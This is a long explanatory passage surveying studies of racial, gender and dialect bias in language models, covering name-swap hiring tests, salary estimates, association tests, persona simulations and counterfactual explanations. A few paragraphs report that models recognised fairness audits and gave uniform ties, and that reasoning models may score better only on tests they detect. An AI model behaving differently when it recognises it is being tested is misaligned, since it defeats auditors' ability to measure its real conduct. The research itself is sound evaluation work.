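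The table gives the results for all 14 models. Positive gaps favour white-coded names or men, and negative gaps favour Black-coded names or women.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Yes to white-coded name only | Yes to Black-coded name only | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
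| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
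| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |

No model released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured white-coded names or men. After a correction for the number of models tested, seven of the 13 newer models favoured Black-coded names, and nine of the 12 with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to behave acceptably overcorrected the bias that the models had first learned from text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the contrast between older and newer models depends on a single model from 2023.

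They also describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the human one, citing 1.6 points from Kline and colleagues. But that study's abstract gives 2.1 points, which makes the two gaps practically equal. Percentage points are a poor basis for the comparison anyway, because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applications. At that rate, applicants with Black-coded names were only about 2% less likely to advance, though about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

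Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, and its impact ratio is about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold.

GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applications in 2,803 pairs, more than one in nine, yet its race gap was close to zero because splits in opposite directions almost cancelled out. Some of these splits may have nothing to do with names. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time and treated the results as deterministic, but models can still answer the same input differently under such settings. Sending identical applications twice would have shown how often the answers differed without a change of name.

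### Why salary estimates can point the other way

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate an applicant's salary and found an advantage for men. They started with 2,484 public résumés without names and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. For example, a woman's version might use "understanding" and "people manager" where the man's used "technical" and "technical lead".

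The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, each in two roles: an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The expert role did not reliably narrow the gap. Across 15 comparisons of the two roles, it significantly narrowed the gap in seven and widened it in two.

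Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model, and they are harder to interpret. The researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group in a sample of full profiles. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing "Black" and "white" versions may therefore mean comparing an application that makes the applicant's group obvious with one that does not.

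Part of the conflict with Gao and colleagues comes from the wording. They changed only the name, whereas the main experiment by Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions too. In a second experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues separated the two. They gave some applications a man's name line (name, title and pronouns) with the wording written for women, and others the reverse. The salary gap then divides exactly into a part from the name line and a part from the wording. For the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions, the results were:

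| Model | From the name line | From the wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The wording produced about 41% of the gap for DeepSeek, 64% for Llama and 68% for Mistral. These shares are rough because they are based on only 300 résumés. In the role of senior expert, the name line had a detectable effect only for Llama, while the wording raised men's estimates in all four models.

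This resolves the conflict for GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested. It was more likely to advance women in the test by Gao and colleagues, and its salary estimates showed no detectable preference for men's names once the wording was the same. The conflict remains for DeepSeek. Gao and colleagues' version advanced women more often by 2.12 points, while Keita and colleagues' version estimated 1.47% higher pay when the name line had a man's name.

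The two results can both be right because the questions differ. A yes-or-no question asks whether a candidate deserves a chance, and developers have strong reasons to train models not to reject women or minorities. A model can treat a salary question as a request to predict what someone earns, and women earn less than comparable men in the labour market reflected in its training text. Keita and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they point out that Karvonen and Marks, using realistic hiring contexts, also found interview decisions that favoured Black and female candidates. An employer who used one model for both tasks could invite more women to interview and then offer them lower salaries.

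The other outputs in this experiment show how easily a paired test can mislead. The models also recommended jobs for each applicant, and the lists for the male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. This may not mean the models steer men and women toward different jobs, because in a small check on GPT-4o-mini, two lists for the same application overlapped no more than lists for a man and a woman. The models' written recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive, mostly because they repeated adjectives the researchers had put into the profiles.

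### Unstable summaries without a losing group

Some employers use language models to summarise applications for a person or another model to judge. In *Bias in the Tails* (April 2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested whether the applicant's name changes the summary. They built 1,073 artificial résumés, attached names from eight groups defined by race and gender, and collected nearly a million summaries from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-32B and a Gemma model. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that evaluated the applicant's fit for the job.

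The factual sentences barely changed with the applicant's name. The evaluative sentence usually changed little too, but occasionally it changed a lot. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and "staff management" when it was a Black man's. The first phrase describes something the applicant can do, and the second something the applicant does. A classifier that rates how much initiative a text attributes to a person, from 0 to 1, scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

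The researchers then had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini score the applicants' fit from 1 to 10. When these judges read the résumés directly, they scored some racial groups consistently higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentences Gemma had written, the differences between groups almost disappeared, but individual applicants' scores became less stable. With a pass mark of 6, the Gemma judge passed an applicant under one name and failed the same applicant under another in 2.9% of comparisons when it read the résumé, 4.4% when it read the full summary, and 10.2% when it read only the evaluative sentence.

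An impact ratio cannot detect this, since no group loses on average. Whether it counts as discrimination is debatable. Nghiem and colleagues consider it a harm because a change of name alone can change the result. But much of the instability does not depend on the name. In 72% to 88% of the cases in which a new name changed the evaluative sentence sharply, running the same name again also changed it sharply. An employer can therefore run each application twice and send those with unstable results to a person, without knowing anybody's race or sex.

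### Newer models, and the influence of the test itself

The models in the last two studies were mostly several years old, and most of those that Gao and colleagues tested were small and inexpensive. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested three closed models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates side by side, which gave 36 planned comparisons between groups. One or two would probably look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference.

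In the yes-or-no hiring test, the racial gap averaged over the five models was 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that did not extend beyond half a point in either direction. That rules out an average gap as large as those Gao and colleagues found in GLM-5.1 or Llama-3.1-8B, but not a gap in one of the five models. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, which was in both studies, favoured Black-coded names by about a point. The null result is weaker for rankings in lending and triage, where the test was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one an earlier study reported.

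The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the ranking, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on that measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false finding. Rewording the instructions seemed to shift the racial contrast by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, until they noticed that the two groups in that comparison had received different applications. With matched applications, the shift was 0.01 points.

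A more serious problem is that models can recognise an audit. When the researchers presented one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also gave ties when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are evidence of neither fairness nor a hidden racial preference. To get around this, the researchers had the models rank candidates of differing quality and balanced the names across many lists. Few models then mentioned, without being asked, that they were in a fairness test. Giving a model one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, at least avoids showing it obvious duplicates.

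Outside hiring, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on descriptions of patients in pain. The descriptions varied race and sex, either with an explicit label or through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main set was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, but the evidence on opioids was weaker, and a smaller first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than race or sex, with the same white male patient receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

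Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, because an auditor who uses only one cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. They also recommend repeating unchanged prompts to measure how much a model's answers normally vary, and testing each configuration that an organisation uses. Even with these precautions, the result applies only to the cue tested. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias. A model that passes a test with names may also fail one that signals race through dialect. The strongest models on sale at the end of 2026 are newer than any in these studies, so an employer who uses one cannot rely on these results.

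### Can an auditor change race or sex alone?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that no two people are identical except for race or sex, although paired tests seem to compare such people. In her view, race is a social status that affects how people interpret everything else about someone, so a researcher cannot add it to a person while leaving the rest unchanged, as they could with freckles. If two applicants, one Black and one white, both list a high school diploma, an employer may assume that the diplomas represent different educations, because segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from the same mostly white school, but the employer might then make other assumptions about the Black applicant, so there is no neutral way to match them.

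Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct a similar objection at causal models. Their example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Women did about as well as men within departments, but because more women applied to competitive departments, the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants overall. A standard causal analysis draws one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. It then assumes that a researcher could alter one link without disturbing the other, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that patterns such as which subjects women study are part of what it means socially to be a woman. If an analyst removes all these patterns, only a bodily feature without social meaning remains, and a preference about that feature would be no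 more than an odd taste.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) accept that race is not a single fixed thing but think that experiments can still study it, because a researcher can vary some of its components. On this view, a test that varies names measures the effect of exposing a decision-maker to a racial cue and need not capture the effect of being Black.

That makes the measurement well defined, but leaves open what to call it. In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that perceiving someone's race can include beliefs about class or criminal record. A researcher who holds those beliefs constant may be removing part of what is under study. They conclude that each test of discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and what fair treatment requires, and that researchers seldom state this theory. They do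 not conclude that such tests are impossible.

In the salary experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave women lower salaries because of their sex if the stereotyped descriptions count as part of how employers encounter women, but it had no detectable bias if only the name line counts. Both measurements are correct, so an auditor should report exactly which cues changed, not just "the effect of sex". Names raise the same difficulty. Critics of Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that employers were reacting to unfamiliar names or inferring a lower social class from them. The textbook chapter points out that neither would make the behaviour acceptable.

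Paired tests still have value as evidence despite these objections, and Kohler-Hausmann herself calls them important and valuable. She thinks people find them persuasive because most believe that applicants who present the same credentials deserve the same answer. That belief applies equally when a model gives the answer.

### What a paired test misses

A paired test cannot detect disparities that arise through the content of an application, because it holds that content fixed. In its original form, the screening tool in the earlier worked example disadvantaged group B only through work history. A paired test of that tool would give both names the same history, so there would be no split pairs and no sign of bias. The textbook chapter makes this point about Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, which probably understated how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks because they kept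 even the applicant's neighbourhood the same within each pair.

The direct effect a test finds also depends on the choice of profiles. In the earlier variation on that example, an eight-point penalty applied only to members of group B with an unbroken work history. An auditor would find an eight-point effect if all the profiles had unbroken histories and no effect if they all had gaps. Neither figure is the average effect on group B's real applicants. Gao and colleagues followed a set procedure to build their profiles, so the differences they found describe how models treat those profiles. To estimate the effect on a company's actual applicants, an auditor needs to know what their applications contain.

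## Tests of associations and indirect cues in language models

GPT-4 disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when asked to assign a workshop on weddings and one on management to a young married couple, Julia and Ben, it tends to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found the same contradiction across many stereotypes. Standard benchmarks had detected almost no bias in the model. On one set of questions that the text didn't answer, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough to keep a job, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information.

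Besides swapping names on applications, researchers who study this contradiction use tasks that do not look like questions about prejudice, or they signal a person's group with cues less obvious than a name.

### Word associations and relative decisions

Bai and colleagues based their first measure, the word association test, on the Implicit Association Test. It is the task mentioned earlier, in which a model assigns each word on a list to Julia or Ben. Half of the words fit a stereotype about one group and half fit a stereotype about the other. The score is

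(share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association. In one response, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gave the maximum score of 1.

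The second measure is the relative decision test. The model writes short profiles of two people from different groups and then decides who gets which role. For example, given a Black and a white candidate, it might recommend one for a job as an executive and the other for a job as a secretary. The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

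The researchers tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three versions of Llama 2. On both the association and decision measures, results for 19 of the 21 stereotypes differed significantly from neutral, though those for sexual orientation favoured gay people. The published test statistics imply that the average association score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero and that about 61% of decisions went against the marginalised group. The models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the association prompts.

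To check whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do an association task and a decision task in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of zero, 73% of decisions would go against the group at a score of one.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The decisions had the same content as the word lists, which the researchers acknowledge makes them less realistic. The model's own word pairs were also in its context when it made the decisions. It had just written "Ben" after "management" and may have continued the pattern. The result shows that GPT-4 is consistent within one response, but not that an association score predicts what it would do with a real application in a separate conversation.

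### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

Apsel and Jones ran the association test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). They used 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, so the averages below are probably higher than for a wider selection.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
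|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's result is the clearest, because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Reasoning made no detectable difference to Gemini or Llama.

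Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring health, so the models associated "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so the researchers suggest that it brings in values about social groups that some models learned in training, rather than suppressing associations in general.

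A model with time to reason may also recognise a test for stereotypes. Vohra and Ravikiran's models usually identified a fairness test when they saw one profile under four names, and a list of career and family words to divide between Ben and Julia is almost as obvious. If the model does recognise the test, a low score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Apsel and Jones warn that reasoning models may have become better only at this particular task.

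*Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* applied the two measures to more than 50 models and found that some newer GPT and Llama models scored higher than their predecessors.

### What an association score measures

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave the association test to people as well as models. Straattaal is a Dutch street language with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The models had to assign Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. With little or no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

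Forty Dutch speakers scored 0.84 on average on a shorter version of the task. In 100 of their 160 tests, they sorted every word according to the stereotype. They had apparently noticed the two categories and sorted by them deliberately, whereas the original Implicit Association Test is designed to capture automatic responses. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the word association test is indirect but not necessarily implicit.

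Direct ratings of who speaks Straattaal correlated more strongly with indirect scores in models than in people. The correlation was 0.58 for models, using a word association test, and only 0.19 for people, using the Implicit Association Test. This suggests that both of the models' tasks draw on the same learned associations, and that a model does not have a hidden attitude separate from the one it states.

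A person can assign a slang word to Mohamed because they know who tends to use it, without thinking any less of him. Likewise, a high score shows that a model has learned an association, but not whether the model acts on it.

Even in people, the Implicit Association Test predicts racial discrimination only slightly, according to a 2015 analysis by Frederick Oswald and other psychologists, which Apsel and Jones cite. Oswald and his colleagues also questioned whether effects of that size matter to society. A defender of the model version can reply that its validity does not depend on the human one, since researchers can test a model's behaviour directly and as often as they like. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that scores on an association test adapted by Ma and colleagues had a correlation above 0.85 with the sentiment of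 text that models later wrote. By contrast, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism had weak or even negative correlations with their behaviour.

The correlation of 0.85 is high, but it concerns neutral words, and writing cheerfully about a word is much more like an association test than hiring someone is. For hiring, association scores can wrongly predict which group a model will favor. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had clearly stereotyped average scores in Apsel and Jones's tests without reasoning, which would lead an auditor to expect them to rate people with Black-coded names as less hireable. But Törnberg (2026), *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found that all 19 models it tested, including these two, rated people with Black-coded names as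 slightly more hireable than people with white-coded names.

The format of the test may also exaggerate bias. A model has to assign every word to one of the names. If it is only slightly more likely to pair "management" with Ben than with Julia, but always gives its most probable answer, it will write "Ben" every time, and a small leaning will produce the maximum bias score. The relative decision test has a similar problem, because the model has to give one person the worse role. When Bai and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, it showed less bias. For example, it approved of female students studying science about 91% of the time.

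### Dialect as a cue to race

Dialect tests can measure bias without making a model choose between two people. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart, which began "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompt did not mention race. They measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

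Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives most strongly associated with the group were all positive, but those most strongly associated with speakers of African American English were all negative. GPT-3.5's stated stereotypes were more favourable than those of GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, but its judgements of dialect showed no significant improvement.

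The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

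No court would decide a case like this, so only the differences between dialects are informative. Those differences may partly reflect subject matter, since the figures combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets, but Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for both kinds of text. They also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

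Törnberg repeated the comparison on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

| Question | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a significant gap |
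|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 14 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 11 of 19 |

The largest gap, in professional tone, is the hardest to interpret. A model could say a text lacks a professional tone because most employers would say so, without judging the writer. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are harder to excuse, since both versions gave the same information about the writer.

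Black-coded names raised hireability by about 3 points on average, while dialect lowered it by 31. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against bias that auditors can easily see, such as a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, but not against bias triggered by less visible cues. He did not test this explanation, but it fits the preference for Black-coded names that Gao and colleagues found in their name-swapping experiment. Testing with dialect matters most for tools that read cover letters or interview transcripts.

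Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether comparison creates dialect bias. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English version, and had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate them from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When rating texts one at a time, all three models already scored the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, but scored the two versions almost equally on determination. When the models rated both versions together, most gaps widened, with DeepSeek's growing by about half on average. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

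Comparison therefore enlarges dialect bias in some models but does not create it. Comparison is also realistic, because employers use models to rank applicants. An auditor should test a model in the format in which it will be used, since results from one format may not carry over to another. After Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, some gaps shrank when it rated tweets separately, but eight of the twelve grew when it compared them.

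In side-by-side comparisons, labelling each tweet with the name of its dialect increased bias in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models express positive stereotypes when race is explicit. The two results are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini were given tweets written in the dialect as well as its name.

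Dialect also affects what models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the probabilities that six models assigned to different continuations of a text. All six assigned higher probabilities to standard English, even after a passage in African American English. Standard English is far more common in training data, so this need not reflect negative associations with speakers of African American English, but it could still lead a writing assistant to change a user's dialect without being asked. The models differed more when they had to choose between two continuations, and Gemma-3 chose African American English 63% of the time after a passage in that dialect.

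### Personas and the atlas of everyday decisions

Many groups have no distinctive dialect or set of names. Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, developed a method that works for any group a researcher can describe. A model first generates personas of a given race, gender or political ideology, each with a name, background and personality. It then role-plays each persona choosing between two options, such as leaving home or staying when a flood may be coming.

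One study tested GPT-4o on 12 cases, combining four situations with three attributes. When researchers described a decision and asked GPT-4o who had probably made it, the answers showed significant bias in one case. When GPT-4o played the characters, the groups differed significantly in 11 cases. In one situation, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed official advice not to join a protest, while every Black and Native American character ignored it.

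Most of this may come from how the model writes the characters. Li and colleagues had asked it to include in each description how the person would probably behave in that situation. When they left out this request, the gender and race differences in GPT-4o's flood decisions disappeared. The model seems to have written assumptions about a group into the character and then based its decisions on them. That is still stereotyping, but it occurred because the researchers asked for a prediction.

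Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, applied the method to everyday life. They paired each of 268 activities from an official American survey of how people spend their time with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario for each pairing, invented 20 characters for each group and played them all. The final atlas contains 506 cases in which the groups made significantly different choices. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, while all characters of other ideologies did. In another, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones.

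The researchers designed the procedure to find disparities, so the result of 506 out of 804 (63%) does not mean that 63% of everyday decisions involve implicit bias. If a scenario did not produce a significant difference, GPT-5.4 could write a new one up to three times, using the size and significance of the previous result as guidance. The researchers did not correct for these repeated attempts.

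The repetition inflates the count in two ways. The first is chance. If groups never really differed, each attempt would still have about a 5% probability of producing a significant result, and four attempts would have a probability of

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

That would produce about 149 false cases among 804 pairings. Since the atlas has 506, chance cannot explain most of them. The second is selection among real differences. Suppose that only 30% of the scenarios someone could write about shopping would divide the groups. Four independent attempts would find at least one such scenario 76% of the time, and feedback could raise that rate. As Alexander and colleagues say, the atlas can show that disparities occur in many areas of life, but not how often they occur.

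They also ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in mostly the same order in more than 92% of cases for each model. However, those models played the characters that GPT-5.4 had written. If GPT-5.4 had written its conservative characters as people who distrust computers, any competent model would have them fill in a paper form. The models would also agree if a group of 20 characters happened to be unusual. A more independent test would have each model invent its own characters.

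A more basic objection is that role-playing a person differs from judging one, since no applicant or patient is involved. Some differences between groups are also real. Li and colleagues found six predictions in earlier research that they could compare with GPT-4o's choices, such as that women evacuate more often than men. GPT-4o's choices matched the predicted direction in all six cases. A simulation in which every group behaved identically would be less accurate.

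The best reply is that the characters are too uniform. In 48.6% of the scenarios in the atlas, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, which real groups seldom do. This matters when companies or governments use simulated people to predict how the public will react. Alexander and colleagues give the example of a city that cuts back its digital services for conservative residents because simulated conservatives always prefer paper. They also worry about personal assistants that guess a user's preferences from the user's race, but their experiment did not test one. Deployed assistants have other information about their users and are rarely told to act as a member of a group.

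The researchers showed 500 American adults pairs of cases from the same set of 306 and asked which should have priority for review. The participants made 8,010 choices but hardly agreed, choosing the same case in only 52.9% of repeated comparisons. Overall, they gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every member of a group had acted alike. The size of the disparity affected their choices only for political ideology.

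Participants' written explanations show a problem with leaving this decision to the public. Participants often treated the model's choices as factual claims about real groups and judged whether they seemed plausible. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought a woman would do exactly that. When male characters called caregivers more often than female characters did, a participant rejected the result because women are "more attentive to children's needs".

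A stereotype that most people believe can therefore escape review because it looks realistic. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and one in which every non-binary character made a name tag ranked 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues recommend that auditors record minority objections alongside the ranking and include people from the groups the model portrays.

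## Evidence from explanations, stated reasoning and model internals

Paired tests and association tests compare a model's answers, so they can show that a name or dialect changes a decision, but seldom why. To find the reason, an auditor can work out which change would reverse the decision, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, or examine its internal calculations.

### Which change would reverse a refusal?

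Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant one point for each $1,000 of annual income, adds ten points for full-time work and takes off four if the applicant is a woman. It approves anyone with at least 50 points. Maria earns $42,000 and works full time, so her score is

42 + 10 − 4 = 48,

and the model refuses her. If her form had said "male", she would have scored 52 and received the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind PreCoF looks for, and because it involves only her sex, it reveals explicit bias.

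Maria's refusal has other explanations too. With another $2,000 of income she would have scored 50, so the lender could truthfully tell her that she earned slightly too little and never mention sex. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations are partial, so a true one can hide an unfair bias. An auditor therefore has to try every feature and not stop at the first explanation that works.

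Now suppose the lender deletes sex from the data and retrains the model, which then refuses 100 women and 100 men. Working full-time would have reversed the decision for 60 of the women and 20 of the men. Working hours explain refusals 40 percentage points more often among women, so they may be a source of implicit bias. The calculation doesn't show whether working hours are a stand-in for sex or a fair indication of who will repay.

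In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) calculate this difference for every feature by changing one feature at a time. They try the common categories for categorical features and values spread across the range for numeric ones. Because the search is exhaustive, a model's owner has no settings to adjust to hide bias.

The PreCoF paper tests its method on five public data sets. Each data set was used to train a model with the protected attribute, a model without it, and a model without either that attribute or the feature PreCoF had ranked highest. The table shows the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

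| Prediction and groups | Top-ranked feature | Gap with protected attribute | Gap without it | Gap without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Reoffending, locals and foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| School grades, boys and girls | School attended | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Passing the bar, white and non-white students | Law school admission test | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
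| Violent crime, non-Black and Black communities | Share of children born to unmarried parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the school data, the explicit bias favoured girls, while the implicit bias disadvantaged them. Three boys would have had a better prediction if they had been recorded as girls, and no girl would have had a better one if recorded as a boy. But the model also relied on which school a pupil attended, and more girls went to the school with lower grades. The explicit bias had partly offset this disadvantage, so removing sex from the data nearly tripled the gap, even though girls had higher grades on average. These numbers are small, as are those in the Catalan reoffending data, where explanations showed explicit bias for seven of 28 foreigners (25%).

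In the bar exam data, removing the admission test score roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. As with national group, PreCoF can't show whether the score itself reflects the effects of unequal schooling.

The method also counts only changes that reverse a decision. In the loan example, a woman who earns $30,000 and works full time scores 36 and would score 40 as a man. She loses the same four points as Maria, but the model rejects her application either way, so the test does not detect the loss. Goethals and colleagues found this problem in data on juvenile offenders. Every feature appeared more often in the explanations for people who were not African American, because their scores were closer to the threshold and a single change was more often enough to reverse the decision. A group further from a good outcome can therefore have fewer explanations that point to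 bias.

Researchers also disagree about whether the altered records have to be realistic. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, object that changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode can produce a kind of applicant who is rare in the population. They instead compare each loan applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome. Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow unrealistic records. If all the men in a hiring data set were tall and all the women short, a search restricted to realistic records would exclude tall women, so it could never show that a woman was rejected because of her height. Goethals and colleagues have the better argument when the aim is to find out what a model responds to, but matching is more useful for finding out how the model treats actual applicants.

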